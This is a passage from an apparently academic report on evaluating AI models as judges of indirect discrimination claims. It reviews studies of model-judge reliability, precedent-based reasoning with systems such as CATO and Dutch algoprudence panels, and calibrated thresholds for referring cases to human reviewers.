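Even a judge that measured true quality perfectly would then probably reach a correlation of only about √0.23, or 0.48. This calculation is rough, but it makes GPT-5.5's correlation of 0.33 look much less poor. The students and the models also ranked the three sets of instructions in the same order. A fairer test would need assessments that varied more in quality, including some bad ones.

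An alpha of 0.41 is not high either. The three models hardly agreed on conciseness (0.08). An evaluator who used only one model could get a different result by switching to another.

### Judging what is reasonable

Proportionality requires a judgment about how much is too much. The closest large experiment concerns reasonableness, a standard used in many areas of law. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) put 25 questions, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat, to 500 people and 26 models. About half of the people gave the amount they considered reasonable, and the others gave the amount they considered ideal. Each model answered every question 20 times.

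The models' answers mostly fell within the range of human answers. They did not differ significantly from human answers on how many inappropriate comments a colleague may make before someone should report them. But the models' answers varied much less. People disagreed about how much notice a landlord should give, while the models' answer was almost always 24 hours. At least half of the models' answers on the price of a demonstration permit were exactly $50. Patel and colleagues observe that the models treated a legal standard like a rule.

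Some typical answers also differed, as these medians show:

| Question | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Share of profits a car maker spends on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Length of a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Ban on a former employee working for competitors | 6 months | 12 months |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |

The researchers describe the overall match as good and say that no typical answer was wildly different, which is hard to reconcile with the figures for detention. They also suggest that the models tend to favour governments and companies. That would matter in a discrimination case, where the judge must decide how much inconvenience an employer has to accept. But the researchers did not design their questions to detect such a lean, and the answers to other questions show no clear lean either way.

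Across all 25 questions, the models' answers were closer to those of men, white people, people aged 45 or over and people with a degree. The differences were small, from 0.10 standard deviations for sex to 0.25 for education, and the human groups differed significantly on only three questions. These results are a reason to check a model judge for such a pattern, but they are weak evidence that the pattern would change many verdicts.

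The models date from 2024 and 2025 and include Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They had to give a number without any facts about the case, and a full case file might produce more varied answers.

### Do models follow the law more strictly than judges?

Two experiments gave models the kind of material real judges receive. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) repeated an earlier study in which 31 US federal judges decided an appeal in a war crimes case. The case had four versions. The precedent favoured either upholding or reversing the conviction, and the defendant, whose attitude was legally irrelevant, had either expressed regret or mocked the tribunal.

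GPT-4o decided each version 25 times. Its decisions depended on the precedent but not on the defendant's attitude, whereas the judges were influenced by his attitude and not measurably by the precedent. When the precedent supported the remorseful defendant's conviction, GPT-4o upheld it every time and the judges about 40% of the time. Law students, who had also taken part in an earlier version of the experiment, behaved much more like GPT-4o. But even when the precedent favoured reversal, GPT-4o upheld about three quarters of the convictions.

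When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict how many of 25 federal judges would uphold the conviction, it answered 18 for three versions of the case and 17 for the fourth. The precedent barely affected these predictions, though it had affected GPT-4o's verdicts when it acted as the judge. The researchers also told it to decide as a legal realist, who takes policy and morality into account. In the version they tested, it reached the same verdict as before and supported it with policy arguments. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that the reasons a model gives determined its verdict.

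*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) reports the later experiment, which compared a rule with a standard. In the original study, 61 federal judges had to choose which state's law applied to a car accident. Kansas limited compensation for pain and suffering to $250,000, while Nebraska had no limit. Under the rule, the law of the state where the accident happened applied. Under the standard, the court had to choose the state most closely connected with the dispute, which the study's designers took to be the state where both parties lived.

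| Decision maker | Gave the expected answer |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

GPT-5 gave the expected answer in all 200 runs. The judges chose Kansas law less often than expected, possibly because they thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman full compensation.

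The standard probably had more than one right answer, however. Posner and Saran think it allowed judges to weigh other links, such as where the plaintiff received treatment. One judge chose Kansas for such reasons, which counted as an error. GPT-5's perfect score therefore shows that it interpreted the standard as the designers did and applied it as consistently as if it were a rule. GPT-4.1 always chose the law of the parties' home state, which was correct under the standard but wrong under the rule. It would have received a perfect score if the test had included only the standard.

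The newest models in this experiment behaved alike, but the older ones differed from one another. In the war crimes case, o4-mini and the Gemini models resembled the students. Llama 4 Scout did too, although the defendant's attitude influenced it. GPT-4.1 was closer to the judges. Neither experiment tested a model newer than Gemini 3 Pro, so the pattern may not hold for the models evaluators would use today.

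In a discrimination case, this strictness might help a model apply the burden of proof consistently, regardless of how likeable the applicant seems. But the model might also apply one reading of "particular disadvantage", such as the four-fifths rule, to every case.

### Expert rubrics

Legal experts can write a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring an answer, that sets out what each finding requires. For "necessary", one criterion might be whether the employer tested at least one alternative on the same applicants. In *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of legal consultations and exam questions, a model judge and three legal experts scored answers against the same rubrics. The model agreed with the experts on 79% of the individual items, with a kappa of 0.59. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on about half.

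Model judges do better still when they have a correct answer to compare with. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior et al., 2025) tested 54 models on checking answers to factual questions against reference answers. Half of them matched or exceeded the agreement between human experts, whose average kappa was 0.80. A new discrimination case has no reference answer. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) asked models a more open question, whether selected passages from human rights cases were enough to explain the outcome. The models' agreement with a legal expert was at best fair, and the estimate, based on only 30 documents, was too uncertain to rely on.

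An experiment on the Thai bar exam shows most clearly what happens when a rubric gives no guidance. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three trained examiners and 26 language models mark the same 15 answers, using the official marking rules and a model answer. On 10 of the answers, the rules determined the mark, and the examiners and models broadly agreed.

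The other five came from one question, where the rules did not cover how to mark a candidate who reached the right conclusion but left out the decisive section of the law. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, and the third gave them 1 or 2. Both readings were defensible. Of the 26 models, 22 scored in or near the majority's range, and none consistently scored like the strict examiner. More capable models were no more likely to do so. The study is small, since only three answers showed the split clearly, but it included models of every size and price.

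A developer who selects the model judge that agrees best with a group of experts will tend to pick one that follows the majority. In a discrimination case, the minority view might be that an employer must accept a loss of two percentage points of accuracy to reduce a gap between groups. A rubric can settle that question, but the people who write it have then made the legal choice and should say so.

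### Separate findings and several judges

Asking a model for findings one at a time can improve the result. In *AppellateGen*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models a first court's judgment and any new facts, and had them draft the appeal court's decision. The data came from 7,351 Chinese cases. In one version, a model wrote the decision in a single step, while in the other, separate agents identified the disputed issues, found the relevant law, predicted the outcome and wrote the judgment.

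Dividing the task into steps raised the accuracy of one Qwen3 model's predictions from 61% to 67%, and two smaller models also improved. But Gemini 2.5 Flash reached almost 67% in a single step, so a better model can do about as well without the division. Appeal courts had upheld the first judgment in 89% of the cases in the dataset. On a sample with the same proportion, always predicting that the judgment would be upheld would be far more accurate than any of these systems.

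Separate findings are useful even if they do not improve accuracy, because a reader can see where the model went wrong. If it accepted the employer's aim but misread the evidence on alternatives, the applicant can challenge that finding. An early mistake can still carry through to the verdict. For example, if the model compares applicants only within each job, it will find no disadvantage and never consider justification. The evaluator could have the model answer the later questions anyway.

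Another remedy is to combine several judges. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark for German public law, cites a study of exam scripts in which pooling three models improved agreement with expert marks by up to 0.15, on a scale where 1 is perfect, over the best single model. Suppose each judge's score contains an error b that all the judges share and an individual error with variance σ². Averaging k judges then leaves:

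average error = b + individual part with variance σ²/k

Using three independent judges instead of one cuts the variance of the individual part by two thirds, but adding judges never reduces b. The Thai experiment suggests that b can be large where the law is unclear. Unanimous agreement among models from different companies is therefore weaker evidence than unanimous agreement among lawyers who were free to disagree.

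### Testing the judge

A model judge could be biased against some claimants. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tested models designed to output decisions by adding a sentence that gave an AI assistant an identity, such as a refugee or a Muslim. The added sentence changed the verdicts no more than a neutral sentence did. But the paper warns against using the test to certify a judge as fair, because identity rarely appears so explicitly in real documents. An evaluator of discrimination claims should also vary the names and dialects in the applicant's statements.

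The evaluator can use invented files to test whether the judge responds to the right facts, much as the war crimes experiment did. Adding strong evidence that the employer tried every reasonable alternative should make the judge more likely to find necessity, while moving the same evidence to another page should make no difference. *BenGER* (2026), another benchmark for German law, includes further checks that would transfer easily. It runs the main judge three times, compares it with five other models and checks it against human graders.

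The most direct test is to compare the model's decisions with real rulings that nobody used to develop the judge. These should be recent, because a model may have memorised older ones. Raina and colleagues chose judgments from April 2025 onwards, but GPT-5.4's training data extends to August 2025 and could include about half of them. Published rulings are also an unrepresentative sample of disputes, since most settle.

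The evaluator should compare individual findings as well as verdicts. In the Finnish credit case, for example, a model that ruled against the bank's score but accepted sex as a variable would have reached the right verdict for a partly wrong reason. The evaluator should also compare the results with a baseline, such as always predicting the more common outcome.

A useful test needs more cases than most of these studies had. If the judge is right about 80% of the time, the margin of error with n cases is roughly:

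1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / n)

If a language model agrees with the courts in about 80% of cases, the 95% margin of error on that rate is 14 percentage points with 30 cases, and about 250 cases are needed to reduce it to 5. There are far too few rulings on algorithms for that, so an evaluator would have to include indirect discrimination cases about ordinary workplace rules. The evaluator could also give the model earlier precedents, and refer cases to a person when the model's answer is uncertain.

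### The objection from legitimacy

Even a model that passed all these tests would have no authority to decide a case. Wachter and colleagues reserve that authority for courts and regulators, which have democratic legitimacy. Posner and Saran doubt that voters would accept being judged by a machine, because they would lose the influence they have through the appointment of judges.

Judges also develop the law. In Griggs, the US Supreme Court held that an employer could break the law without intending to discriminate, two decades before Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII. A model that applied the existing law perfectly might never have reached that decision. On this view, some of the departures the experiments counted as errors are part of a judge's job.

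Defenders of model judges can reply that the evaluator needs no more authority than an auditor, because the employer can ignore its advice and the applicant can still go to court. This is convincing when the evaluator reports possible problems, but less so when it certifies a system as lawful. Most rejected applicants will never bring a claim, so a court may never correct a wrong certificate.

Another reply is that human judges fall short of the same ideal. In the war crimes study, sympathy for the defendant affected the judges' decisions, but none of them mentioned it in their reasons. A model's stated reasons may be no more faithful to how it reached its decision, however, and the parties often cannot inspect the reasoning that produced them. In the human rights cases, GPT-5.4 did much of its reasoning in text that OpenAI does not release. A litigant can at least challenge a human judge's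 reasoning on appeal, and a legislature could create a similar right for decisions by models.

*Judge AI* also describes research on bail in New York, where the law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would flee. A statistical model predicted this risk so much better than the judges that using it could have reduced jailing by 42% without any increase in crime. But few areas of law have a single outcome to predict, as bail did, and no later event shows whether a disadvantage to women was proportionate.

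Posner and Saran suggest limiting models to low-stakes disputes that require applying rules mechanically, with human judges reviewing the results. Some questions in a discrimination claim might qualify, such as whether the applicant filed it in time. The question of whether the CV program is a proportionate means of finding good staff would not qualify, because people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about the answer. The employer and the applicant could agree to accept a model's verdict, as they might accept an arbitrator's, but an applicant who had not agreed would still be entitled to a tribunal.

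## Evaluation by comparison with decided cases

A court deciding whether the CV program is a proportionate means of finding good staff would look at how earlier courts applied the same test. An evaluator can do this too, with or without a language model. This partly answers the objection that nobody can see how a model interprets "proportionate", because the employer and a rejected applicant can both read the earlier cases and argue about how similar they are to this one.

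### How lawyers reason from earlier cases

Suppose the program marks applicants down for career breaks. A rejected woman could cite Bilka, a case in which a department store restricted part-time workers' pensions. Both employers applied a neutral rule about working patterns that disadvantaged women. She would argue that this employer must also prove a real business need.

The employer would try to distinguish Bilka by pointing to a difference that justifies another result. It could argue that a recent break affects how well someone does the job, whereas the store's rule had nothing to do with ability. Arguing that it does not run a department store would not help, because the legal test does not depend on what an employer sells.

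The weight of a case also depends on who decided it. In common law countries such as the United Kingdom and the United States, lower courts must follow the rulings of higher courts on similar facts. The Court of Justice's interpretation of a directive binds national courts across the EU. An opinion from the Dutch equality body is not binding, and a settlement does not decide any legal question. An evaluator who only counted similar cases would ignore these differences.

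### HYPO and CATO

By the early 1990s, Kevin Ashley had built HYPO, a program that compared American trade secret cases. Its successor, CATO, describes each case as a set of factors, which are typical patterns of facts that favour one side. CATO has 13 factors for each side. For example, taking security measures favours the plaintiff, who owns the secret, and disclosing the secret to outsiders favours the defendant.

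Bench-Capon (2021), in *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions*, illustrates the method with two decided cases and a new one, called Bribed:

| Case | Factors for the plaintiff | Factors for the defendant | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceived | Security measures; defendant used deception | Disclosed to outsiders; available elsewhere | Plaintiff |
| NoMeasures | Defendant bribed an employee | Disclosed to outsiders; available elsewhere | Defendant |
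| Bribed | Security measures; defendant bribed an employee | Disclosed to outsiders; can be reverse-engineered | ? |

The argument has three steps:

1. The plaintiff cites Deceived, which the plaintiff won and which shares two factors with Bribed.
2. The defendant distinguishes Deceived, because this time nobody used deception and the information can be reverse-engineered. The defendant also cites NoMeasures, which the defendant won and which shares two factors with Bribed as well.
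3. The plaintiff downplays the differences. Bribery is an improper method just as deception is, and information that people can reverse-engineer is much like information they can find elsewhere. The plaintiff then distinguishes NoMeasures, where the owner had taken no security measures.

CATO groups its factors under issues, such as whether the defendant used improper means. One factor can substitute for another only if both relate to the same issue.

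Later researchers asked when an earlier case settles a new one. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) describes two answers by the philosopher John Horty. Under his result model, a new case must have the same winner if it contains every factor that favoured the earlier winner and no additional factor for the loser. Under his reason model, the new case need only contain the factors the earlier court relied on, again with no additional factor for the loser.

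The reason model makes each precedent more useful. In Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery, the plaintiff had kept secret a cocktail recipe that others could easily have duplicated. His product was also unique, but the court did not mention this when it discussed duplication. Bench-Capon therefore reads the case as showing that security measures can outweigh ease of duplication even when the product is not unique.

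According to *Towards Supporting Legal Argumentation with NLP* (2024), another program, CABARET, combined rules with cases, using the cases to deal with ill-defined terms in the rules. This approach would suit indirect discrimination. The conditions in section 19 of the Equality Act would be the rules, and earlier cases would help to decide what counts as a "particular disadvantage" or a "proportionate" means.

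An evaluator still has to decide which factors are present. If they record the CV program's 18-point gap as "particular disadvantage: yes", the comparison starts from a legal conclusion that the employer may dispute. They should therefore record the gap itself and compare it with the gaps in earlier cases.

### Can language models compare cases?

*Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues, 2025) tested six language models on pairs of cases described by four CATO factors each. Every model found all the differences that weakened the analogy. The models then had to say whether a lawyer could emphasise or downplay a given difference, and GPT-5 did best, with 92% correct. In the hardest task, they had to list every significant difference, meaning one that a lawyer could emphasise and the other side could not downplay. The five reasoning models gave a fully correct list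 in only 11% to 34% of the problems.

These models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better. But the researchers obtained the correct answers from an ordinary program that applied fixed rules. An evaluator could have a language model find the factors in the documents and use such a program to compare the cases.

Models seem able to find factors in simple texts. In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (Zhang and Ashley, 2026), people checked 220 short passages, and their labels matched the models' labels in 217. But a language model had written each passage to express a particular factor, and a simple classifier based on words and word pairs could also identify the factors almost perfectly. Judgments and company documents are longer, and often leave it unclear whether a factor is present.

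### Case repositories and case law grounding

Other researchers have used cases to guide the behaviour of AI systems. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, proposed a procedure for building a library of them and tried parts of it on requests for legal advice:

1. The researchers collected 33 initial cases, many of them from an online forum.
2. In six workshops, 20 legal experts identified the facts that affected how an AI system should respond. For a company that sold the data of people who played its games, these included whether any players were children.
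3. GPT-4 wrote new versions of a case by changing one of these facts at a time.
4. Members of the public would rate possible responses to each version and correct unrealistic details.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) explains that people can agree about a case without agreeing on a principle, which is one attraction of this approach. For the CV program, experts could judge versions in which removing the penalty for career breaks lowers accuracy by one, three or ten percentage points. Their opinions would give an evaluator some guidance where no court has ruled, but would not have the force of law.

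In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2023) tested whether past decisions guide people and models better than written rules do. The tasks were to decide whether to remove comments from three Reddit communities and to rate the toxicity of posts as two groups of people would. For each new item, a program retrieved the 15 most similar past items. A person or a language model then chose which of them were true precedents, and the new decision had to follow from those.

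In four of the five groups, decisions based on past cases matched the group's own decisions significantly more often than decisions based on rules. The improvement was 16 to 23 percentage points for people and 21 to 33 for models. When people saw the past cases but could decide freely, the improvement in those four groups was no longer significant. In the fifth group, people showed a significant improvement over rules, of 20 points, when they could decide freely, but not when the past cases were binding.

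The results are less encouraging for discrimination law than they look. The experiment counted a moderation decision as correct if it matched what the community decided, so it measures consistency with past practice. The program also searched for texts with similar meanings. For the CV program, such a search might find disputes about recruitment software and miss Bilka, which concerned pensions but raised the same issue about working patterns.

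Past cases can also mislead a model. The 2026 study *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* tested the effects of the cases' facts and recorded outcomes separately. It found that when the outcomes were missing, all six Claude and GPT models approved fewer requests after seeing cases that deserved approval than after seeing cases that deserved denial. Perhaps the new request looked weak beside strong ones. A model judge that has just read about a flagrant case of discrimination might similarly be too lenient towards a milder one. The evaluator can check for this by giving the model the same file with different precedents.

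### Algoprudence

The Dutch paper *Hoe 'algoprudentie' kan bijdragen aan een verantwoorde inzet van machine learning-algoritmes* (Meuwese, Parie and Voogt, 2024) proposes creating more cases without waiting for a court, an approach it calls algoprudence. A group of experts and other interested people examines an algorithm and publishes reasoned advice, which other organisations can apply to similar systems. Unlike case law, the advice is not binding and there is no hierarchy of deciding bodies. Meuwese, Parie and Voogt all hold positions at Algorithm Audit, the foundation that later studied the Dutch student grant score.

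One of the foundation's first cases concerned a model that Rotterdam used between 2017 and 2021 to select people on welfare for re-examination. According to the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, the city ranked every recipient by risk and referred the top 10% for investigation. Some only had to provide documents, while others received home visits.

Algorithm Audit asked a panel which characteristics a city may use for this kind of selection. The five members were two academics, the ombudsman for the Amsterdam area, a researcher from the Rotterdam ombudsman's office and an alderman from Tilburg. They met in June 2023, and the foundation published their advice that November as *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023). They concluded that cities could use algorithmic profiling under strict conditions, and assessed 17 variables:

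| Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|
| Age | Postcode or district |
| Missed appointments with the city | Sex or gender |
| Reminders to supply information | Low literacy |
| Taking part in a back-to-work programme | ADHD |
| Type of household | Visits to a psychologist |
| Lower benefit because of shared housing costs | Number of children |
| | Sector of work experience |
| | Assertiveness |
| | Professional appearance |
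| | Type of contact with the city |
| | Reason for an appointment |

The panel regarded postcode and low literacy as proxies for characteristics such as ethnic origin. It considered assertiveness subjective and said that data about work sectors soon become outdated because the job market changes. By contrast, it saw a reasonable connection between missing an appointment and whether someone is cooperating with the city.

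The purpose of the selection also mattered. A city might legitimately use low literacy to find people who need help with their forms. But the panel assumed that re-examination was mainly a strict and stressful check, and it rejected using low literacy to select people for that.

The panel also rejected XGBoost, the machine-learning method Rotterdam had used, which combines hundreds or thousands of decision trees. The city could have explained a selection only by saying how many trees had selected that person. The panel wanted explanations that a resident could challenge, for example that the city had selected people of a certain age in a certain type of household. It recommended simpler methods, regular changes to the profile, and continuous random checks to reveal bias.

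The reasons are more useful to other organisations than the list. The panel did not measure how much each variable contributed to a disparity, and Meuwese and colleagues acknowledge that every characteristic correlates with protected ones to some degree. Type of household is on the acceptable list, but the instruction to skip student housing may have widened the disparity in the student grant checks. El Aazani and colleagues describe the list as a suggestion that organisations must reconsider in each context. They also present their conclusions as ethical advice, which often goes further than the law requires.

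Meuwese and colleagues think the reasoning could also apply to a similar case in Amsterdam, which tested a more explainable model on new welfare applications before abandoning it in 2024. They expect such advice to have some influence even though it is not binding. An official who departs from it will need a good reason, and a court may be less forgiving of an authority that ignored published guidance.

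It is less clear what happens when two bodies disagree. In 2026, a Dutch state commission took a stricter position than the panel and called for an end to data-driven profiling. In its *Voortgangsrapportage principes voor profilering* (2026), the commission objects that authorities often profile the same groups repeatedly, which an assessment of one algorithm can easily miss. Neither body's advice is law, so a city has to compare their reasons.

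### A worked comparison

Suppose a city pays a supplement to people who live alone and wants to find recipients who secretly share a home. It gives each recipient a score based on age, district and missed appointments, and staff check people strictly in order of their scores. This process selects people with a migration background 2.5 times as often as others. The city has compared the score with random checks and tested a version without the district, which found far fewer cases of abuse. It asks the people selected for documents and stops their supplement until it has approved the documents.

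An evaluator could compare this with DUO's checks on student grants:

| Factor | Favours | DUO | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large disparity by origin in who is checked | Claimant | Yes | Yes |
| Score uses a likely proxy for origin | Claimant | Yes | Yes |
| Employees' choices widened the disparity | Claimant | Yes | No |
| Agency never tested its criteria | Claimant | Yes | No |
| Unannounced home visits | Claimant | Yes | No |
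| Finds more abuse than random checks | Agency | Yes | Yes |
| Agency tested a less harmful alternative | Agency | No | Yes |

The city can point to four differences that weaken the comparison. The claimant can argue that the absence of employees' choices matters little, because the city's score produces a large disparity by itself. She can also argue that the absence of home visits matters little, because stopping someone's money is also a serious burden and bears on the same issue of whether the harm is out of proportion to the benefit.

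The other two differences are the significant ones because both concern the evidence that the criteria are necessary, and she has no obvious substitute for them. If the city had tested nothing, its position would be much closer to DUO's, even though its score uses different variables. It makes no difference that DUO dealt with students and the city deals with people living alone.

The student grant case does not decide the city's case under either of Horty's models. Under the result model, it does not apply because the city's case lacks three factors that favoured the claimants against DUO. It would still not apply if the city had done no testing, which suggests that the model is too strict for this purpose. The reason model cannot be applied without a deciding body's reasons, and the government apologised before any public body had applied the whole legal test.

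A better method is to look for a separate precedent on each issue, as Bench-Capon recommends. The Finnish credit case is closer on the use of district. The tribunal rejected the bank's use of place of residence because the bank had not shown that data about an area proved anything about an individual resident. The city could reply that a request for documents is less serious than a refusal of credit. CHEZ carries more weight because it comes from the Court of Justice. The court required the electricity company to prove that tampering remained a major risk in the district concerned, and the city would need similar evidence for the districts its score marks as risky.

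This comparison shows that the evaluator should ask for the test results and the evidence about each district, and it shows which differences the city has to prove, but it does not produce a verdict.

### Where the method fails

Courts have decided very few cases about algorithms. Chen and Zhang retrieved 15 past cases for each new decision, which may be more than the total number of judgments on algorithmic discrimination that Sargeant and Magnusson found in 2025. An evaluator therefore has to add older cases, such as Bilka, that concern ordinary rules, and then decide whether the use of software is a relevant difference.

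The available cases are also a biased sample. Of the five main European cases described earlier, only the Proctorio decision cleared the software. A program that copied the majority outcome would find against every organisation, whatever the facts. Lawful systems are probably underrepresented, because people have little reason to bring a claim when an organisation can show good evidence for its criteria. Expert panels could partly correct this bias by examining systems that nobody has complained about.

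Settlements add little to this comparison because they don't provide findings or reasons. An evaluator can treat the settlement with the student loan company Earnest as a warning that using a college's default rate in lending decisions may lead to a dispute, but should not count it as a case the lender lost.

The same fact, such as missing evidence about alternatives, can favour different sides in different countries. A library that combines cases from several countries must therefore record which side each factor favours in each jurisdiction.

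The law can also change after a decision. In *Kaderwet toetsing algoritmen*, the Dutch members of parliament Six Dijkstra and Kathmann propose a law that would require qualitative and quantitative tests of the government's risk-profiling algorithms. If it passes, an agency that never tests its criteria could breach a specific duty, whether or not those criteria discriminate.

*Case as Judge* (2026) describes a content moderation system that compares each new post with a library of labelled posts, so a platform that changes its policy can edit the library without retraining the model. The researchers tested the system on 50,000 posts, 10,000 of which had different labels under the new policy.

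An evaluator has no authority to relabel court decisions when the legal standard changes, whereas a platform can relabel old posts because it writes its own policy. If American courts accepted the Justice Department's view that a practice need only be convenient for a valid business purpose, the evaluator could not relabel Griggs as a win for the employer, because no court has decided whether the diploma requirement and aptitude tests in that case would have met the weaker standard.

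## When a person should decide

No statute or ruling sets how much accuracy the employer must give up to reduce the CV program's 18-point gap. An evaluator has no authority to decide this, and a model judge can also make mistakes on questions that are already settled. The usual answer is to send selected cases to a person, which is called human escalation.

The person who decides could be a recruiter checking the program's decision about one applicant, or a lawyer checking the evaluator's finding that the program puts women at an unjustified disadvantage. The recruiter can notice that the program overlooked a qualification, but she can't see a gap between groups in a single CV. A penalty for career breaks can look reasonable in every application she reads. The lawyer sees the results for all 2,000 applicants and the employer's justification, but learns little about whether a particular applicant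 deserved an interview.

Checking individual decisions is therefore no substitute for examining the system as a whole, which British public bodies have a legal duty to do. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) discusses the Bridges case of 2020, in which the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached its equality duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The finding did not require proof that the software was biased.

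### What should trigger a referral

The most obvious reason to refer a file to a person is low confidence. If a model judge classifies the CV program as unjustified in 11 of 20 runs on the same file, its verdict is close to a coin toss. Disagreement between models is another reason, although models that agree may share an error.

A file can also be unlike anything the evaluator has seen. Many precedents on part-time work bear on a penalty for career breaks, but few precedents concern a program that scores applicants' voices. The evaluator can count the similar cases that courts or experts have decided, and refer the file to a person if there are too few.

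A person should decide some questions however well the model performs. One is whether the employer must accept 50 more wasted interviews to find 30 more suitable applicants. This is a value judgment, and a model might give the same confident answer every time. The evaluator should list such questions in advance and refer them to a person regardless of the model's confidence. Applicants and employers should also be able to ask for a referral, since they may know of a problem that isn't in the file.

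Most triggers for human review need a threshold. Barach recommends sending flagged hiring decisions to people instead of changing them automatically. He warns that a threshold can send reviewers too many cases if it is too sensitive and miss harm if it is too lax. A threshold that Barach tuned on one dataset worked poorly on another.

### Selective evaluation with a guarantee

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, developed a way to choose the threshold for confidence. The model gives a verdict on a case x only if its confidence c(x) is at least λ. The aim is:

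P(model agrees with people | c(x) ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

α is the largest share of disagreements with people that the evaluator will tolerate among the cases the model decides. The method finds a threshold λ that keeps disagreements within this limit with probability at least 1 − δ. If α and δ are both 0.1, the model should agree with people in at least 90% of the cases it decides, with at most a 10% chance that the sample produced a threshold that misses this target.

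The procedure has four steps:

1. People label a calibration set, which contained 500 examples in the main experiments.
2. The model judges the same examples and receives a confidence score for each.
3. Starting from a very high threshold, the evaluator counts the disagreements among the examples above it and calculates an upper limit for the true rate of disagreement.
4. The evaluator lowers the threshold until this limit exceeds α, then keeps the last threshold that passed.

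Suppose an evaluator has 500 labelled discrimination files and tries two thresholds. At 0.9, the model decides 200 files, and its decisions differ from the experts' on 10 (5%). The upper limit is about 8%, so the threshold passes. At 0.8, it decides 300 files, and its decisions differ on 24 (8%). The upper limit is 10.4%, so the threshold fails. The evaluator would keep 0.9 and refer the other 300 files to people.

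Models' stated confidence tends to be too high. Jung and colleagues instead estimated confidence by showing the model examples of how several people had judged earlier cases, having it imitate each person, and measuring how much the imitations agreed. They tested the whole method on summaries and chatbot answers, repeating each test 1,000 times with different calibration sets.

| Method | Summaries judged | Runs that met the 90% target | Chatbot answers judged | Runs that met the 85% target |
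|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges everything | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, trusting its confidence | 89.6% | 42.0% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| Calibrated thresholds | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

The calibrated method's guarantee held in about 90% of runs, as it should with δ at 0.1, but the method left more than a third of the cases undecided. "Escalate" in the paper's title means passing a case to a stronger model. If no model is confident enough, the case gets no verdict. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a newer judge that searches the web when it is uncertain and flags the case for human review if that does not help. The researchers did not carry out the review, so the evaluation excluded the flagged cases. Neither guarantee covers the cases left for people, which are probably the harder ones.

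The guarantee also depends on future cases resembling the calibration set. The guarantee still held when Jung and colleagues calibrated the judge on answers from some chatbots and tested it on answers from others. Going from disputes about pensions to disputes about software is a bigger change. A new ruling could also make old labels wrong.

The main practical obstacle is getting enough labelled cases. Even if the model never disagreed with the experts, it would have to decide at least 22 calibration files to support a 90% target, because 0.9²² is just under 0.1. One disagreement raises the minimum to 38. Because rulings on algorithms are scarce, experts would have to label older or invented cases, and the guarantee would then cover agreement with those experts rather than with a court.

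### When experts disagree

When several people label a case, the method counts the majority's answer as correct. Suppose two of three employment lawyers think an employer must accept a two-point loss of accuracy. A model that gives their answer with high confidence counts as correct, so the threshold will not send the question to a person, even though the third lawyer disagrees.

The confidence score partly reflects this disagreement. In a test on chatbot answers, an average of 81.5% of people chose the majority answer in cases the model left undecided, compared with 90.2% in cases it decided. The difference is statistically significant but modest, so the model would decide many disputed cases without sending them to a reviewer.

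An average score can hide how common disagreement is. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed three sets of human ratings used to test model judges on software tasks. In one, six people rated how well short notes described changes to code, on a scale from 0 to 4. All six gave the same rating to only 8.5% of the notes. The researchers also compared each person with the rest of the panel, which gave a fairer human baseline than earlier studies had used. The best model judges from those studies scored below this baseline overall. The researchers traced some models' apparent advantage over people on disputed items to the way the earlier comparisons pooled ratings or selected items.

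One recommendation is to report an AI judge's results separately for items on which people mostly agree and items on which they often disagree. For discrimination cases, an evaluator could keep every expert's answer and use the disagreements to identify which kinds of question a person should decide.

*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) separates real disagreement among experts from an LLM judge's lack of information about their views. More labels reduce only the lack of information, so the paper recommends having experts label the items where it is greatest. That makes sense for improving the LLM judge, but in legal decisions someone still has to choose when experts disagree. An employment lawyer can supply a settled rule that the model lacked, but a disputed value judgment needs a court, a regulator or at least a panel that publishes its reasons.

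### When the model is confidently wrong

Lail also tested whether a model's stated confidence indicates when its predictions are wrong. GPT-5.6 Terra received descriptions of 500 three-sided dice, predicted how each would fall, and rated its confidence from 0 to 100. When the description contained no information about the die's bias, the model's average confidence was 90.9. With only a weak hint, confidence fell to 0.4, although the predictions were about equally wrong. With strong information, the predictions were almost perfect, but confidence was only 14.8.

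The model did no better on a language task in which 100 people had labelled each pair of sentences. Its confidence averaged above 90, but the error in its predictions of the labels was three times the unavoidable minimum. Lail then compared ways of choosing which items to send to experts. For the same number of labels, choosing items by the judge's estimated ignorance removed 15.0 units of error, compared with 8.2 for its total uncertainty. Choosing the items with the fewest existing labels removed 14.3, which supports using a count of similar cases as a trigger.

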